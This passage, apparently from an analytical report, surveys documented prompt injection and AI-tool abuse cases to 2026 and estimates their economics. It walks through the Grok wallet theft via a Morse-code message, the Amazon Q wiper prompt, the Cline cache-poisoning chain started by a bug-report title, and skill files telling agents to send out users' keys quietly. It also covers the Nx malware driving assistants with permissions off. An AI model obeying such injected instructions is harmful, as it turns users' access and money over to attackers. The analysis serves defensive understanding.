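The best-documented theft by prompt injection happened on May 4, 2026. Someone used a message in Morse code to move cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet linked to Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X. Most of the money came back. Victims lost far less money in the earlier cases, and none in several of the best known.

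### Chatbots that could only talk

The $1 car in chasepd's example comes from a real case. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the dealer's chatbot to agree with whatever customers said and to call every offer legally binding. The visitor then offered $1 for a new Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer didn't sell the car, and the chatbot had no power to sell it.

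A month later, customers of the parcel company DPD found that its support bot would swear if they told it to, and DPD switched it off. Willison (2025) quotes an article in The Economist that called this abuse annoying rather than costly. Willison had told the magazine that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until that happened.

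Neither company had agreed to be a target, but the attacks caused only embarrassment because the bots could only write text. Freysa controlled money, but that money was the prize in a game, so winning it was not theft.

### The wiper prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services that programmers can install as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the extension telling the assistant to destroy its user's work. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt targeted files on the user's computer as well as storage, servers and user accounts in Amazon's cloud, and described this as "cleaning" the system. If the assistant had followed the prompt, it would have used the programmer's own access, so the cloud deletions might have looked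 like the customer's decision.

Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, gives the attacker's alias as lkmanka58 and dates the insertion to July 13. Amazon released the altered extension four days later as version 1.84.0.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the attacker used an access token from the project's automatic build system to add code to the extension's public repository. The token's permissions were too broad, and the next release included the code automatically. AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so it had changed nothing in any customer's systems.

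The attacker contacted the news site 404 Media and, according to BeyondMachines, wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". That would make the prompt a protest, though a reckless one if the error was accidental. AWS's bulletin doesn't address whether the error was deliberate. AWS first acknowledged the incident on July 23, six days after the release. McLaughlin criticized the delay in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

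The Amazon Q attack, often cited as a prompt injection, fooled no AI system. The attacker broke in with a badly configured token, and the only step that depended on an AI system obeying a prompt never ran. The case fits best as a planted payload, placed in a software release instead of a web page. The claim that customers lost nothing comes from AWS, which had an interest in making it, but the code was public, so others could check whether it would run.

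### The break-in at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers began using Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the report's title went straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands on the machine it was using. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how an attacker could use this setup to reach Cline's users.

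1. The attacker submits a report with a title that tells Claude to install a helper program before doing anything else. The program belongs to the attacker and starts running as Claude installs it.
2. Claude's job had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly test version. The attacker's program fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then discards the older files to make room, and the program puts doctored files in their place.
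3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads the doctored files and runs them. They copy the tokens that Cline uses to publish its software.
4. Those tokens work for the main version of Cline as well as the test version, so the attacker can publish an update that looks official.

Khan tried the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran the planted program every time. He reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times over the next five weeks. He received only an automatic ticket number in reply, so he published the details on February 9.

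Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that the company then removed the bot within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

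On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant that MemGhost later targeted. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later.

The Hacker News (2026) reported about 4,000 downloads in that time, and Microsoft's security team saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) includes an estimate of around 90,000 downloads in a normal week, which is a little over 4,000 every eight hours. The downloads therefore seem to have been Cline's usual traffic, which the attacker did not have to attract. The number of people affected is probably lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems download packages too.

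Cline calls the added script benign, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but installing an agent on thousands of computers without their owners' permission is still unauthorized access. The attacker could have used the same script to install an infostealer, and Willison (2026) was relieved that the attack had gone no further. Cline found no sign of exposed user data, and no account of the incident mentions stolen money.

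The attacker's identity is uncertain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the attacker as a bug hunter, with an account name resembling GitHub's own, who came across Khan's test before Khan published it and took advantage of Cline's silence. If that is right, the attacker found the flaw during the almost six weeks that Khan's private report gave Cline to fix it.

It is also uncertain whether the attacker used prompt injection, though the break-in itself is not in doubt. Khan found strange failures in Cline's nightly builds between January 31 and February 3, with traces typical of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. Somebody had apparently tampered with the cache before the flaw became public. Khan thought the bug-sorting bot was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't tell whether the attacker had used it. Cline's account explains how an attacker could have used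 the bot to get the token, and the AI Incident Database states only that the attacker "reportedly" did so. A log of Claude installing the attacker's program would settle the matter, but without one, prompt injection is only likely.

### A message in Morse code

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to a bot, including in public posts on X that tag the bot's account, Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's X account had interacted with Bankrbot, so it had a wallet. By May 2026 the wallet held at least 3 billion units of DRB (DebtReliefBot), a minor cryptocurrency.

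CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the public record of the transfer.

The attack began with a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that expanded what Grok's wallet could transfer. CryptoSlate describes the attacker as finding the membership already in the wallet. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the attacker reportedly sent it there, which would mean the attacker increased the wallet's spending power.

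The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok replied publicly with the English translation, which tagged Bankrbot with an instruction to send 3 billion DRB to a certain address. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

Grok had done an ordinary translation. Giskard (2026) suggests that the message looked harmless to Grok's safety checks, which may be why the attacker chose Morse code over plain English. Bankrbot had also followed its normal rule that an account's posts can control that account's wallet. The rule makes sense for people, who usually post their own words, but not for a chatbot that will repeat or translate almost anything a stranger sends it.

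The attacker needed only a public message, not a password or private key, so the case counts as prompt injection under the test set out earlier. Better access rules would still have prevented it. CryptoSlate lists a spending limit, a list of approved recipients and human confirmation among the controls that could have stopped or reduced the transfer.

Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from injecting prompts into another. The team left that protection out when it rewrote the bot, and Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account. Account owners could already turn off commands from X replies, but somebody responsible for Grok's account would have had to think of doing so.

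#### How much the attacker took and returned

The number of tokens is on the public blockchain, but their value in dollars is less certain.

| Source | Value of the 3 billion DRB |
|---|---|
| Giskard | $150,000 to $174,000 |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 |
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 |

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, another AI-generated entry in its monitor, values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000 to $180,000 in the next. All these figures depend on the market price at the time. The attacker sold the tokens at once, and Giskard notes that the sale disturbed the price, so the attacker may have received less than any of these amounts.

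0xDeployer said that the attacker returned 80% of the funds and that the remaining 20% would be discussed with the community of DRB holders. AMBCrypto reported that the attacker returned 80% to 88%, in two other cryptocurrencies, but cautioned that official statements had not fully verified the details. If the attacker kept between 12% and 20%, the permanent loss was between $18,000 and $40,000.

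CryptoSlate found reports that the attacker had kept some of the money as an informal bug bounty. Normally the vendor decides whether to pay a bounty and how much. According to Giskard, the attacker took everything, sold it and returned most of the money only after DRB holders had identified them. The quick sale is good evidence that the attacker wanted the money. The attacker's social media account has since disappeared.

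The evidence for this theft is better than for any other case here. Bankrbot announced the transfer, anyone can look it up on the blockchain, and Bankr's developer explained which safeguard was missing. The exact wording of the prompt is unknown because the attacker's post was gone by the time CryptoSlate looked for it, and it may have contained other tricks besides Morse code. But Bankr responded by blocking commands from Grok, which would have made little sense if the thief had used a stolen key.

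### Malicious skills and instruction files

Criminals can also attack agents through add-ons such as skills. A skill is a small package that shows an agent how to do a particular job. It is often just a text file of instructions, but it sometimes includes code. People share skills in public collections, and an agent that loads one will usually follow its instructions.

The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 during that period, while the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. The higher malicious count is about one in 300 of the skills examined, but a single popular skill can reach many people.

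ESET counted files, some of which may never have been installed. Only some of the skills it classed as malicious can override a user's instructions, which is prompt injection. Others download ordinary malware or are hacking tools for attackers to use themselves. The fivefold rise shows that people are making more malicious skills, but we can't use it to calculate the number of victims.

In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) of Google describe an injected instruction in a skill file on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. The file told the agent to send the user's passwords and access keys to an outside address as "maintenance", and advised it not to mention this because it might confuse the user. No antivirus product had flagged the file in almost two months. *Beyond source code* identifies no one who lost anything to it.

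Another of their examples is a settings file inside a fake coding challenge, which Google linked to a hacking group it already tracked. The attacker is better documented, but the file is a poorer example of prompt injection. It made the code editor fetch and run a program when someone opened the project, which works even if the programmer has never used an AI agent.

The best evidence of attacks by ordinary criminals comes from skills, which are add-ons for OpenClaw. On February 1, 2026, Levi (2026) found nine malicious skills from a single attacker on ClawdHub, a skill marketplace, where they had been downloaded about 6,880 times in total. Levi believed this was the first documented attack of its kind designed to compromise agents through the text they read. The same month, Trend Micro described attackers using OpenClaw skills to spread Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), malware that steals information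 from Apple computers.

The makers of AMOS sell it to other criminals as a service, so it has the tools and division of labour that industrialized exploitation requires. But they built that business on infecting Macs by any available route, and a malicious skill is one such route. Neither Levi's download count nor Trend Micro's description of the malware shows how many people lost data, and some of the downloads may have come from researchers and automated scanners.

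Field Effect, a security company, did find AMOS running on a real Mac. Its monitoring picked up a strange series of commands from the coding agent Cursor, which had downloaded a file from an untrusted address, made it executable and run it. Earlier reports had connected the address with fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The guides were part of a "ClickFix" campaign, a type of scam in which a web page persuades people to run a harmful command themselves.

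This could have happened in at least two ways. Cursor may have found a fake guide while looking for help and followed it, which would be indirect prompt injection against a real victim. Or the user may have found the guide, believed it and pasted the command into Cursor, in which case the scam fooled a person and the agent did what its user asked. Field Effect's list of commands is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the agent had read just before the download.

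*AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) drew attention to AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents read. Anyone who can alter the file can give the agent instructions. This technique would count among the real losses only if an attacker had used it on someone who hadn't agreed to a test.

### The total so far

The table places each case at the highest level that its evidence supports.

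| Case | Way in | Level of evidence | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer, December 2023 | A customer's chat message | Closest to a demonstrated attack, though the dealer hadn't agreed to it | None |
| DPD, January 2024 | Customers' chat messages | Closest to a demonstrated attack, though DPD hadn't agreed to it | The use of a chatbot |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An access token with too many permissions | Planted payload | None, according to AWS |
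| Cline, February 2026 | Probably the title of a bug report | Probably an attack with a victim | Unwanted software on up to about 4,000 computers |
| OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | Add-ons in a public marketplace | Planted payloads from real criminals | Unknown |
| Mac infected through Cursor | A fake guide, read by the agent or its user | Possibly an attack with a victim | Unknown |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | A Morse-code message on X | Attack with a victim | $150,000 to $200,000 taken, of which $18,000 to $40,000 was probably never returned |

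None of these cases amounts to industrialized exploitation. The Grok theft is the only one with a known loss of money, so the documented total for all of them is $150,000 to $200,000. Even before the refund, that is well short of the millions that Willison was still waiting for in September 2025.

This total is a minimum. It leaves out the time Cline and its users spent cleaning up and anything AMOS stole through a skill, because nobody has published a figure for either. It also leaves out the losses that OECD's monitor attributes to the web payloads Zscaler found, for which no victim has come forward. One more theft as large as the one involving Grok would roughly double the total.

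The total depends even more on which crimes it includes. The table excludes the Nx malware of August 2025 because it used AI tools on computers it had already infected. It also excludes the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* reports that the intruders were already inside when they used an internal AI tool to reach other engineers' machines. Counting the Binance theft as prompt injection would make the total more than 30,000 times larger.

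## Why criminals used AI as a tool before they attacked it

Criminals have used AI far more often than they have attacked it. They write phishing emails with chatbots, fake voices for phone scams and run hacking software on other people's AI accounts. One economic argument for why this happened goes as follows:

1. Criminals already had businesses that made money.
2. AI made those businesses cheaper or more profitable at once.
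3. Attacking AI systems took new skills, new targets and new ways to cash out, which means turning stolen access, data or tokens into money the criminal can keep.
4. So criminals put AI to work before they tried attacking it.

The order of events fits this explanation. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, went on sale in mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. The Morse-code attack on Grok's wallet, the first prompt injection known to have stolen money from an unwilling victim, came almost three years later. But the order would have been the same if criminals had always wanted to rob agents but had found none with anything to steal, so each premise needs its own evidence.

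### The businesses criminals already had

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes criminal forums in early 2026 that work much like ordinary online marketplaces. Sellers collect reviews, and unhappy customers can take complaints to arbitration. Recruiters already hired coders, blockchain developers and people skilled at deceiving victims, and they have begun advertising for AI prompt engineers.

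Criminals can still make money with older methods. The research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance put losses from hacks of decentralized finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain) at $621 million for April 2026, the highest monthly total since March 2022. It traced 66% of the exploits to compromised access controls, which attackers can exploit whether or not the victim uses AI.

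A criminal with a steady income has less reason to experiment. But an established criminal market also has money launderers and buyers for stolen passwords, who would be useful to anyone who got prompt injection to work. Steady income therefore better explains why criminals would delay using prompt injection than why they would never use it.

### Lower costs and a doubtful figure for profit

AI companies have reported cases of criminals using AI to commit existing kinds of crime with less labor. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Data extortion was already an established business, but here one person with an agent did work that would normally take a team. OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report described a similar general pattern,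 with attackers mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster.

The evidence about profit is weaker. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) repeats an estimate that AI-enabled scams are 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, and credits it to Binance Research. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, originally published the estimate in January 2026. It compared scam operations that had blockchain links to sellers of AI tools with operations that had none. Those with links took in an average of $3.2 million each, and the others $719,000.

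That ratio compares the scammers' income before expenses. It doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since operations that were already large are more likely to buy AI tools. Some of the "traditional" scams probably used AI too, because a scammer who paid for an ordinary chatbot subscription by card would have left no link on the blockchain.

Binance's researchers also put the cost of AI-powered exploits at about $1.22 per smart contract (a program on a blockchain that can hold or move cryptocurrency). They expected this to fall by a further 22% every two months. The figure matches the average cost of examining a contract, not of producing a working exploit, in a test that Anthropic published in December 2025. In that test, an agent examined 2,849 contracts for $3,476 and found two new flaws that it could exploit, so each working exploit cost about $1,738. The two exploits were worth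 $3,694 in total, only $218 more than the search had cost.

Many criminals had not adopted AI even by 2026. Sophos found that only a limited number used generative AI in their toolkits for deceiving people, and it hadn't verified many of the sellers' claims. One seller advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a long-established hacking tool, with a connection to Claude. Sophos saw this as mostly a convenience for buyers that added little new technique. Some forum members worried that AI would take away paid work such as writing malware, and others told their colleagues to rely on their own skills.

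AI does lower some of criminals' costs, but it is too strong to say that it does so "at once". If criminals were slow to adopt a tool that could help them the same day, it is less surprising that they were slower to try an attack with uncertain returns.

### How much was new about attacking AI

The skills were less of an obstacle than the argument implies. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study of 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 by the security company Bitsight. Jailbreaking was the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters over the period. Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, but both involve wording a text so that a model complies, so practice at one should help with the other.

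A criminal jailbreaking a chatbot gets an answer in seconds and can keep rewording the request, but one who hides malicious instructions in an email usually hears nothing if they fail. The criminal can't tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the message or no AI system ever read it. To practise, they would have to set up a copy of the victim's product, as researchers do.

Bitsight also found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. That figure combines all three subjects, so it could have risen without any more talk of injection, since criminals who want an agent to do the hacking would also mention agents and MCP. AI-related discussion overall grew by 45%, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Part of the ransomware drop probably came from police takedowns and moves to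 private channels, so it isn't good evidence that criminals were moving from ransomware to AI.

Turning stolen data into money may not require much that is new either. A password leaked by an agent is worth as much as the same password copied by an infostealer, and the Grok attacker sold the stolen tokens immediately. Internal company documents are harder to sell, but in March 2026 SnowTeam announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen corporate data and sell it in portions. If it works as advertised, it would be as useful to a thief who took documents through an attack like EchoLeak as to one who broke in with a password.

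Finding targets was probably the hardest part. Criminals can buy lists of email addresses and scan the internet for servers with a known flaw, but it is much harder to find out which companies have an agent that can pay invoices and what that agent reads. Until recently, few such agents existed. The premise is right about targets, but this point overlaps with slow adoption, one of the five explanations set out earlier, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

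### Stealing the use of a model

Stealing access to an AI model has something in common with both using AI as a tool and attacking someone's agent. A company that builds software on a commercial model gets an API key, a secret string of characters that lets its programs use the model and identifies which account to charge. A thief who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

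Stolen access to AI models has a ready market. In one thread that Sophos found, a seller offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and the post quickly attracted interest and endorsements even though the seller was new to these marketplaces. Bitsight found a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI whose buyers paste in stolen keys, set a spending limit and give an agent a list of targets. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but those figures came from the seller's own dashboard and Bitsight couldn't verify them.

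Cheap access to AI models isn't always stolen. Pogorelec reports that a reseller called CloseRouter charged $0.053 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) for GLM, a Chinese model, about 95% less than the official price of $1.12. But anyone can download GLM and run it on a rented server, so CloseRouter wasn't necessarily selling access that someone else had paid for.

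The best evidence of how criminals use a hijacked model comes from a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes one that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, attackers mistook it for a real model and sent it the full instructions for their hacking agent.

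The attackers instructed the model to scan the internet for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. They gave it about 74 tools and included a jailbreak in the prompt. Part of the jailbreak said that reading files full of secrets was ordinary development work and that the model should never refuse or warn anyone. An attacker might use the same excuse in a payload aimed at a company's coding agent, but these attackers didn't need to inject anything because they wrote the whole prompt themselves.

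These criminals wanted the computing power and capable model that a paying customer gets. They also got anonymity and didn't have to worry about a provider banning their account. It makes sense that criminals would value these things before an agent's permissions. Thieves can sell keys in bulk because a key works the same way whoever owns it, but an agent's access to one firm's supplier list is worth something only to a thief who knows the list exists and has a use for it.

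Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings files. We can't infer from the total how many criminals were involved, because one automated scanner can send thousands of requests. But the requests do show that people are already searching the internet for AI systems they can use without permission. Their targets include MCP servers, which connect models to tools. A thief who takes over one may get access to the owner's data as well as free computing.

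### The Nx malware

In some cases, intruders used the victim's own AI tools after getting in by other means. The clearest case involves Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build JavaScript projects. On August 26, 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx on npm. When a programmer installed one, a script searched the computer for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it found in a public repository under the programmer's GitHub account.

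The script also checked for three command-line AI assistants: Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the assistant with permission requests turned off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets or wallets.

The assistant saved the attackers some programming, because people store secrets under all sorts of file names and a model can pick likely places to look. But the malware was already running with the programmer's permissions, so it could open any file that the assistant could. Ordinary code in the same script collected GitHub and npm tokens, and would have done so on a computer with no AI assistant.

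The attackers had earlier used a command injection, which involved no AI model, to get the token for publishing Nx. Nx's build system ran the title of a proposed code change as part of a command. The Cline break-in probably also began with a title, that of a bug report, but in that case Claude read the title and decided what to do.

### CrowdStrike's 90 organizations

CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organizations with "injected" prompts, but that word could cover malware like this as well as real prompt injections. If most of the 90 were infected by Nx or something like it, the count measures how often malware found an AI assistant on a computer it already controlled. CrowdStrike would need to publish how each prompt reached the tool to separate the two kinds of case. Until then, adding all 90 to the attacks with a victim would make prompt injection look like a common crime.

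### The $6.3 billion Binance theft

The theft from Binance in October 2026 was far larger, and an AI tool played a part in it. Binance published its investigation on November 3. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length, and a Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) adds some details. Binance refers to the three employees as Engineers A, B and C.

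| Date in 2026 | What happened | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who worked on the company's wallets, clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software | Engineer A had been trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | Engineer B had interviews for a job at a company that didn't exist and downloaded an "assignment" containing malware | None reported |
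| October 20 | The attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineers A and C, and found a token on A's that allowed them to deploy software | The AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others |
| October 29, 17:15 to 19:56 | The attackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A and ran a malicious script | None reported |
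| October 29, from 20:05 UTC | Five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, and other thefts followed until 23:56 | None reported |

Binance had noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed Engineer A's credentials, but by then the attackers knew what A did and who A's colleagues were.

Landymore (2026) reports that an advertisement led an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool to a fake copy of Homebrew, which programmers were using long before AI assistants existed. The same advertisement could have deceived someone installing a database. These facts support a much weaker claim than the article's title, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, which blames the theft on employees who wrote software by describing it to an AI tool.

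Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues more persuasively in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The poisoned software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission were all familiar, and "none of it required a model".

#### Did the attackers use prompt injection?

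Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Neither Reuters' account nor Muncaster's quotations from the report include any mention of prompt injection or any explanation of how the attackers got from the AI tool to the other two computers. In its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance mentioned a compromised laptop but no AI tool.

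At least three explanations fit the published facts:

- The tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, and the attackers, working from Engineer B's computer, simply told it to. That would be misuse of a tool after a break-in.
- The attackers altered the tool itself, so that Engineers A and C ran malicious code when they used it. That would be ordinary software tampering. The word "compromised" points slightly this way, as does the fact that Binance later rebuilt the tool.
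- The attackers planted instructions in something that the tool read while working for Engineers A or C. That would be indirect prompt injection, carried out from inside the company.

A log of the tool's inputs and actions on October 20 would probably settle the question. Even if the third explanation is right, injection was one step in a theft that also depended on malware on Engineer B's computer, a stolen token and a way of authorizing transfers. Attributing the whole $6.3 billion to injection would be misleading.

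The final loss will also be smaller than the headline figure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

### Why these cases shouldn't count as prompt injection

These cases could reasonably be counted as prompt injection. The owner of an infected computer never wanted Claude Code to list wallet files, but it followed a stranger's instructions to do so.

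The Nx malware gave its prompt to the assistant the same way a user would, so the assistant had no outside content to mistake for an instruction. A perfect method of separating instructions from data would have stopped EchoLeak but not the Nx attack. A company that mistook the Nx attack for prompt injection might buy a filter for web pages and emails when it needed to check the software its programmers install.

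Counting these cases would also hide the difficulties that may be holding criminals back. The Nx attackers' malware could start the assistant and choose its settings, so they didn't have to get an agent to find a payload or obey it over its user's request. Their success is no evidence that criminals can make payloads work reliably from outside.

These cases do show that criminals have noticed what a company's AI can access. The Nx attackers wrote a prompt for three different assistants, so they must have expected to find them on many programmers' computers. At Binance, after the attackers had fooled one engineer, an AI tool helped them get to two others who worked on the wallets. How much it helped is uncertain, because they might have found another route, such as sending malware to colleagues from Engineer B's account.

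The Binance attackers may not be typical criminals either. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, though North Korea denies it. A state-backed group can spend five months on one target, which few people who live off phishing could afford to do.

Break-ins like these could still make prompt injection easier later. An outsider usually doesn't know which AI tools a company has, what those tools read or what they are allowed to do, but an intruder can find out. When Binance replaced Engineer A's computer in June, the attackers lost their access but kept what they had learned about the wallet team. An intruder who had studied a company's AI tools could likewise use that knowledge to write a payload after losing access.

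## What prompt injection earns a criminal compared with older methods

A scammer can estimate what a payload will earn with one line of arithmetic:

profit = N × a × s × m × V − C

- N is the number of times that anyone or anything reads the payload.
- a is the share of those readers that are agents able to do what it asks, such as make a payment.
- s is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the AI system does what the payload says.
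- m is the share of the gains that the criminal manages to cash out.
- V is the value of one success.
- C is the cost, including the time it takes to write the payload, test it and get it in front of agents.

To be worth a criminal's time, prompt injection has to earn more than the best alternative open to them, such as another crime. Someone who makes $3,000 a month from phishing would be worse off giving it up for a scheme that makes $2,000, even though that scheme is profitable.

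### A million reads for $2,000

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a web page with a hidden request for $200 gets 1,000,000 visits from people and programs. One visit in a thousand is by an agent able to pay, which leaves 1,000 visits. The request works on 2% of those, so the scammer receives 20 payments, or $4,000. The scammer cashes out half, which gives $2,000 before costs.

Most of the shortfall comes from the small share of readers that are agents able to pay (a), rather than the low success rate (s). A million reads would earn the scammer only $100,000 even if all 1,000 agents obeyed, but $2 million if every reader were an agent able to pay and the success rate stayed at 2%. Poor returns and slow adoption are largely the same explanation for the gap, because both a and the value of each success (V) depend on how many people have given agents money to spend.

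Some real payloads are written to collect much less than $200. The fake Python page that Zscaler found was written to collect $3. With the other numbers unchanged, a million reads would earn its owner $30, and a million reads of the related page selling running shoes for $45 would earn $450.

By contrast, the theft from Grok's wallet took a single message (N = 1), sent to a target the attacker had chosen, which was able to pay and did. V was $150,000 to $200,000, and m was only 12% to 20% because the attacker returned the rest. The attacker kept $18,000 to $40,000, as much as 9 to 20 million reads would earn in the example. But the attacker had to find that target first, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar on other bots and got nothing.

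Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why so few of the possible attacks on internet users ever happen. The economic answer is that a criminal who attacks everyone earns the average return, while a demonstration needs only one success. Suppose one company in 10,000 has an agent that would pay a fake $20,000 invoice. A company picked at random is then worth only $2 to the thief on average. If finding out whether a company has such an agent costs more than $2, the thief loses money by looking, even though the attack always works on the companies that have one.

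### The same sum for phishing

Phishing has a big advantage in a. Nearly everyone who reads a phishing email has a password or a bank account to lose.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a rough figure for V. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025. Losses were about $216 million, or about $1,130 per complaint.

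Suppose a phisher sends 1,000,000 emails and one recipient in 10,000 falls for them. The 100 victims lose $113,000 in total, and the phisher cashes out half of that, making $56,500 before costs, or 28 times as much as in the prompt injection example.

The response rate there is invented, so it is more useful to work out how low it could be. If each victim lost $1,130, the phisher would make slightly more than $2,000 at a rate of only four victims per million emails, whereas the payload needed 20 agents to follow its instructions.

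The $1,130 average could be too high, because people who lose a small sum may not bother to complain. It could also be too low, because some people report a phishing email without having lost anything, and because a stolen password can lead to a much larger theft that the victim reports as a different crime.

The FBI's figures also give some idea of m. In 3,900 cases in 2025, its recovery team tried to get banks to freeze stolen money before the thieves could move it. The thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and the team froze 58% of it, so the thieves could have kept at most 42%. But the frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported that year. The team can do little for victims who notice late, and most complaints never become one of its cases. Half is a reasonable guess for m across phishing as a whole.

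This figure may be too high or too low for prompt injection. A bank can reverse a card payment, and an agent's owner might spot an odd $200 charge, but cryptocurrency is harder to recover.

### Frauds worth more than $100,000 each

Phishing is at the low end of the crimes the FBI records, measured by average loss. The averages below are each crime's reported losses divided by its number of complaints.

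| Crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Malware | 893 | $19.4 million | $21,700 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |

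In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and gets a company to send money to the wrong account, as the thief did with the roofing firm's bookkeeper. A criminal who cashes out half of an average case makes $61,500. The hidden request for $200 would have to be read about 31 million times to make that much.

Investment fraud costs far more to run. The FBI describes organized groups in Southeast Asia that use human trafficking victims as forced labour. Their workers meet people through text messages, dating apps or social media, win their trust and show them fake profits on a fake trading site. A payload needs none of this labour, but it can't persuade someone to sell their house. The FBI stopped one fraud victim who was about to sell theirs to invest $500,000.

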